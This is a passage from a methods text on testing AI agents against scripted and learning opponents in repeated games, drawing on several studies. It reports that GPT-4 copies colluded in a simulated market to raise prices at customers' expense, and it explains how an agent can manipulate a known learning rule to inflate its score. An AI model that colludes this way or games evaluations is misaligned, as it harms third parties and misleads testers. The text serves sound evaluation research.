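Win-stay, lose-shift repeats its last move after either of the two higher payoffs and switches after either of the two lower ones. The human figures come from 232,298 choices by 2,612 people. *Predicting Cooperation with Learning Models* (Fudenberg and Karreskog Rehbinder, 2024) collected these data from 17 papers. People mostly kept cooperating after both players had cooperated and kept defecting after both had defected. When one had cooperated and the other had defected, each cooperated about a third of the time in the next round.

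An opponent with these human rates can test reciprocity. In the long run, an agent that always cooperates with it earns about 2.72 per round, and one that always defects earns about 1.28. Because the opponent's next move depends on only four possible outcomes, a tester can calculate the best reply exactly. In a long match with no known end, the best reply is to cooperate in every round.

The opponent also takes longer to forgive than the copier in the previous section, which repeats the agent's last move 90% of the time. If the agent defects once after a run of mutual cooperation, it gains about 2.0 in that round but loses about 5.3 over later rounds, even if it goes straight back to cooperating. Against the copier, the later loss was 2.4.

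Like the copier, this opponent is strictly still a fixed one, because its rule never changes even though its moves respond to the agent's.

Rules of this kind may also describe AI opponents. Huynh, Dao-Sy and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding LLM Agent Behaviours via Game Theory*, trained classifiers on simulated games to recognise four strategies: always cooperate, always defect, tit-for-tat, and win-stay, lose-shift. They then applied the best classifier to ten-round dilemmas between language models. The method works only if the record includes some defection, because a player who cooperates ten times with a cooperator could be following any of the four strategies except always defect.

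### How well learning models predict people

People in these experiments played a series of matches with different partners. Fudenberg and Karreskog Rehbinder's model assumes that they learn only how to open a match and that after the first round they follow constant last-round rates. The chance of opening with cooperation is:

P(cooperate first) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(−0.268 + 1.291·Δ + e)))

Δ measures how safe cooperation is. It is the chance of another round minus the chance at which always defecting would do as well as cooperating until someone defects, if half of all partners used each strategy. The term e is the player's experience, which starts at 0. After each match, the model adds 0.182 times the player's total payoff from that match to e if the player opened with cooperation, and subtracts it if the player opened with defection. The model rescales payoffs so that a round of mutual cooperation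 is worth 1 and a round of mutual defection is worth 0.

With the payoffs used here and a 75% chance of another round, Δ is 0.15, and a new player opens with cooperation 48% of the time. After a four-round match of mutual cooperation, that rate rises to 66%. If the player instead defects against a cooperator in the first round and both then defect for three rounds, the rate falls to 39%.

Fudenberg and Karreskog Rehbinder tested the model on laboratory sessions they had left out when estimating it. In a harder test, they also left out every game with a similar Δ. The table gives the typical error in predicting a session's average cooperation rate, in percentage points.

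| Method | New sessions | New range of Δ |
|---|---|---|
| The same rate for every session | 22.7 | 29.7 |
| Regression on Δ | 13.7 | 16.0 |
| Best machine-learning method | 12.0 | 15.3 |
| Fudenberg and Karreskog Rehbinder's model | 11.7 | 13.3 |

The model's lead over the best machine-learning method isn't statistically significant in either column, but the model has only six parameters, and a tester can use it to simulate an opponent's moves. Models that assume people learn which whole strategy to use did worse on new sessions, with errors of 13.2 points for reinforcement learning and 13.8 for belief learning. So the opponent that chose between tit-for-tat and constant defection is useful for testing, but probably not the best stand-in for people.

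A model that predicts a session's average well may still predict one partner's next move poorly. *Neural Networks for Predicting Human Interactions in Repeated Games* (Kolumbus and Noti, 2019) studies the harder problem of predicting individual moves, using data from Selten and Chmura's twelve games, described earlier. For each game, Kolumbus and Noti trained a network on the other eleven and had it predict each player's next move from both players' last 20 moves.

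The best network predicted people's moves correctly 79.5% of the time. It beat a reinforcement model, a version of fictitious play, and simply predicting that people would repeat their last move, which was right about three quarters of the time. A player who best responded to the network's predictions would have earned 87.5% of what they could have earned with perfect foresight, compared with 78.3% for the best fixed prediction.

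With more than 11 rounds of history, giving the network the payoffs no longer improved its predictions. That is convenient for forecasting but a drawback in an opponent, because a network that receives only moves can't respond directly if the tester changes the payoffs. Each of these games also has a single equilibrium, in which both players randomise, so the results are weak evidence of how well such a network would imitate reciprocity in a prisoner's dilemma.

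### Learning partners and people

Crandall, Oudah and colleagues (2017), in *Cooperating with Machines*, compared 25 algorithms by having them play repeated games with one another. The games covered all the main types of two-player, two-action game. Only S++ was among the best on all six performance measures at every game length.

S++ has a set of strategies and an aspiration level, its estimate of the average payoff per round it can achieve. It picks a strategy that could meet this level, follows it for several rounds, and then adjusts the level based on the payoffs it received. This makes it slow to abandon a cooperative arrangement that yields high payoffs.

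S++ was less successful with people. People and S++ cooperated about as often as people did with each other, and neither pairing cooperated consistently. The researchers then built S#, a version of S++ that could send and respond to short messages from a fixed list. In their final study, 66 people played three games with S# or with another person, without knowing which. Allowing messages doubled the rate of mutual cooperation, both between people and between people and S#.

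Pairs of S# players cooperated more than pairs of people did. The researchers attribute the difference to some people defecting after cooperation had been established and some breaking their promises. An agent tested only with S# would get little practice with either behavior.

The study supports using learning algorithms to screen agents, but not to replace human partners. An agent that does well with 25 algorithms that send no messages may still need messages to cooperate reliably with a person.

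### A market with three kinds of rival

In *Strategic AI in Cournot Markets*, Deshpande and Jacobson (2026) tested language models in a market where firms choose how much to produce and total output determines the price. Firms could also invest to lower their costs. In two-firm markets, the language model faced one of three rivals: a fixed player that always chose its equilibrium output and investment, a player that best responded to the previous period, or a copy of the language model.

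GPT-4 settled on the equilibrium in all three runs against the fixed rival and all three against the best-responding one. When two copies of GPT-4 played each other, they restricted output, sometimes to about half the equilibrium level. In nine runs, average prices ranged from 10% to more than 80% above equilibrium. Tests with only the fixed and best-responding rivals would have missed this behaviour, which benefits the firms at their customers' expense.

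A simpler market with no costs shows why a best-responding rival can discourage restraint. Suppose the price is 12 minus total output. In equilibrium, each firm produces 4 and earns 16, but if both produced 3, each would earn 18. If only the tested agent cuts its output to 3, a best-responding rival raises its own to 4.5, and the agent's profit falls to 13.5. The rival adapts every period, but like the fictitious player in the prisoner's dilemma, it considers only the current period's payoff.

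Deshpande and Jacobson conclude that the models colluded deliberately. They found that the models nearly always chose the most profitable investment, and that play would have moved quickly to equilibrium if both firms had switched to best responses. These findings make a simple failure to optimise less likely, but they don't show that either model would have punished a rival for producing more. A tester could test for punishment directly by having a scripted rival restrict its output for many periods, raise it once, and then restrict it again.

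The sample is also small, and the models are several generations old. GPT-4o reached equilibrium against the fixed rival in two of three runs, and GPT-4 Turbo in one.

In markets where GPT-4 ran all five firms, average prices were 12–32% above equilibrium. When best-responding players replaced the two largest firms, prices fell almost to the equilibrium level. The mix of opponents can therefore change how the same language model behaves, so testers need to report that mix with their results.

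### Learners can be steered

In the simple market, the tested agent earns 16 at equilibrium, but it can earn 18 by always producing 6, because the best-responding rival then settles on producing 3. Deshpande and Jacobson count equilibrium play as optimal against a best-responding rival, but here equilibrium play would have a policy regret of 2 per period. Their market has a different demand curve, so the size of the effect there, if any, would have to be calculated separately.

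Producing 6 is a commitment of the Stackelberg kind described earlier, although this rival makes an exact best response. *Strategizing against No-regret Learners* (Deng, Schneider and Sivan, 2019) studies how large such an advantage can be against a no-regret learner, which is one whose external regret per round shrinks towards zero. Under mild conditions, a player facing such a learner can earn almost the Stackelberg payoff per round. The player can't do better than that in the long run if the learner has only two actions, but sometimes can if the learner has three.

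The table adapts their example. Each cell gives the agent's payoff, then the learner's.

| | Learner plays Left | Learner plays Middle | Learner plays Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent plays Top | 0, 0.1 | −2, −1 | −2, 0 |
| Agent plays Bottom | 0, −1 | −2, 1 | 2, 0 |

The best the agent can earn by committing to one strategy is 0. Suppose the learner always picks the action that would have earned most so far, and the match lasts 100 rounds:

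1. The agent plays Top for 50 rounds. Left builds up a total of 5 for the learner and Middle falls to −50, so the learner plays Left and the agent earns 0.
2. The agent switches to Bottom. Left's total drops to 0 within five rounds, and the learner moves to Right.
3. Middle would now earn the learner 1 per round, but its total stays below 0 until the end. The learner therefore keeps playing Right for about 45 rounds, and the agent earns 2 in each.

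The agent averages about 0.9 per round by exploiting the learner's long memory. A high score against a known learning rule may therefore reflect skill at manipulating the rule rather than skill at cooperating or bargaining.

One defence is to use a learner with low swap regret. Swap regret measures how much a learner would have gained by replacing every use of one action with another. In the example, the learner would have gained 1 in each of those 45 rounds by playing Middle instead of Right. Deng and colleagues prove that if a learner's swap regret per round shrinks to zero, a player facing it can't earn more than the Stackelberg payoff per round in the long run.

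Adding noise is a less reliable defence. Su and Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis (2026), in *Noise Shapes the Surplus*, show that in zero-sum games a player who knows the learning rule can often still profit when random errors affect the learner's scores. With a common choice of learning rate and under certain conditions, the player's total gain grows at least as fast as the square root of the number of rounds. If it grows exactly that fast, a match 100 times as long gives ten times the total gain but a tenth of the gain per round.

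Steering can also help both players. In the stag hunt, an agent that keeps hunting stag can lead a fictitious player to do the same. As with weak partners, evaluators can tell this kind of influence from exploitation by checking the opponent's payoff.

### Starting beliefs and the length of the match

The correct reply to an opponent that learns can depend on what the opponent believes at the start. Suppose an opponent in the stag hunt gives its initial belief as much weight as 10 rounds of evidence, and hunts stag once it thinks the agent will do so at least 75% of the time. The agent has to hunt stag alone for 10 rounds before the opponent joins if that initial belief is 50%, and for 22 rounds if it is 20%.

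| Opponent's initial belief | Total from always hunting stag, 50 rounds | Total from always hunting hare, 50 rounds | Match length at which the two are equal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 160 | 150 | 40 rounds |
| 20% | 112 | 150 | 88 rounds |

In a 50-round match, the agent should keep hunting stag against the first opponent and hunt hare against the second, even though both learn in the same way. An agent that doesn't know the opponent's initial belief or the length of the match can't work out which choice is right.

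Knowing when a game will end also changes how people play. Embrey, Frechette and Yuksel (2017) found that in dilemmas with a fixed number of rounds, people come to cooperate conditionally up to a certain round and then defect. Among pairs that establish cooperation, the first defection comes earlier as players gain experience. An opponent fitted to matches with no known end would not reproduce this pattern.

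Finding the best reply is easy in small games. In the 50-round stag hunt, the opponent's belief depends only on how many times the agent has hunted stag, so a program needs to check only 1,275 combinations of round and belief, working backwards from the end. Larger games can be much harder. Su and Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis (2026) prove in *The Complexity of Strategizing Against No-Regret Learners* that, unless P = NP, which most computer scientists doubt, no efficient method can always keep its loss per round, compared with the best sequence of moves, below a certain fixed amount. The result covers a broad class of learning rules, but it concerns the worst case in games that grow with the length of the match.

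Learning also makes results less repeatable. Fudenberg and Karreskog Rehbinder simulated groups of 14 players who all followed the same learning rule. In one game, after 10,000 matches, cooperation rates in the middle 90% of groups ranged from 0% to 79%. Small differences in early luck had led groups of identical players to very different cooperation rates. A tester who uses a group of learners therefore needs many separate runs, each starting from the same beliefs.

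### Combining opponents

Using a mixed set of opponents can show whether the agent tells them apart. Suppose the agent plays half its matches against a fixed opponent that cooperates 90% of the time and half against the opponent with human last-round rates. The best reply is to defect against the first and cooperate with the second.

| Agent | Fixed opponent | Human last-round rates | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
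| Always cooperates | 2.70 | 2.72 | 2.71 |
| Always defects | 4.60 | 1.28 | 2.94 |
| Makes the best reply to each | 4.60 | 2.72 | 3.66 |

Constant defection has a higher average score than constant cooperation only because half the matches are against the fixed opponent. If only a quarter were, constant cooperation would have the higher average. Reporting a separate score for each opponent avoids this problem and shows which opponent the agent misjudged.

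A tester could add a learner that chooses between whole strategies, to test whether the agent can build trust over several matches. The tester can also randomize the learner's initial beliefs and learning rate, and withhold some update rules during development, to discourage agents from exploiting a single rule.

A tester who screens agents with artificial opponents should still try at least one low-scoring agent with people. Otherwise, the tester can't tell whether the screening rejected an agent that people would have worked well with.
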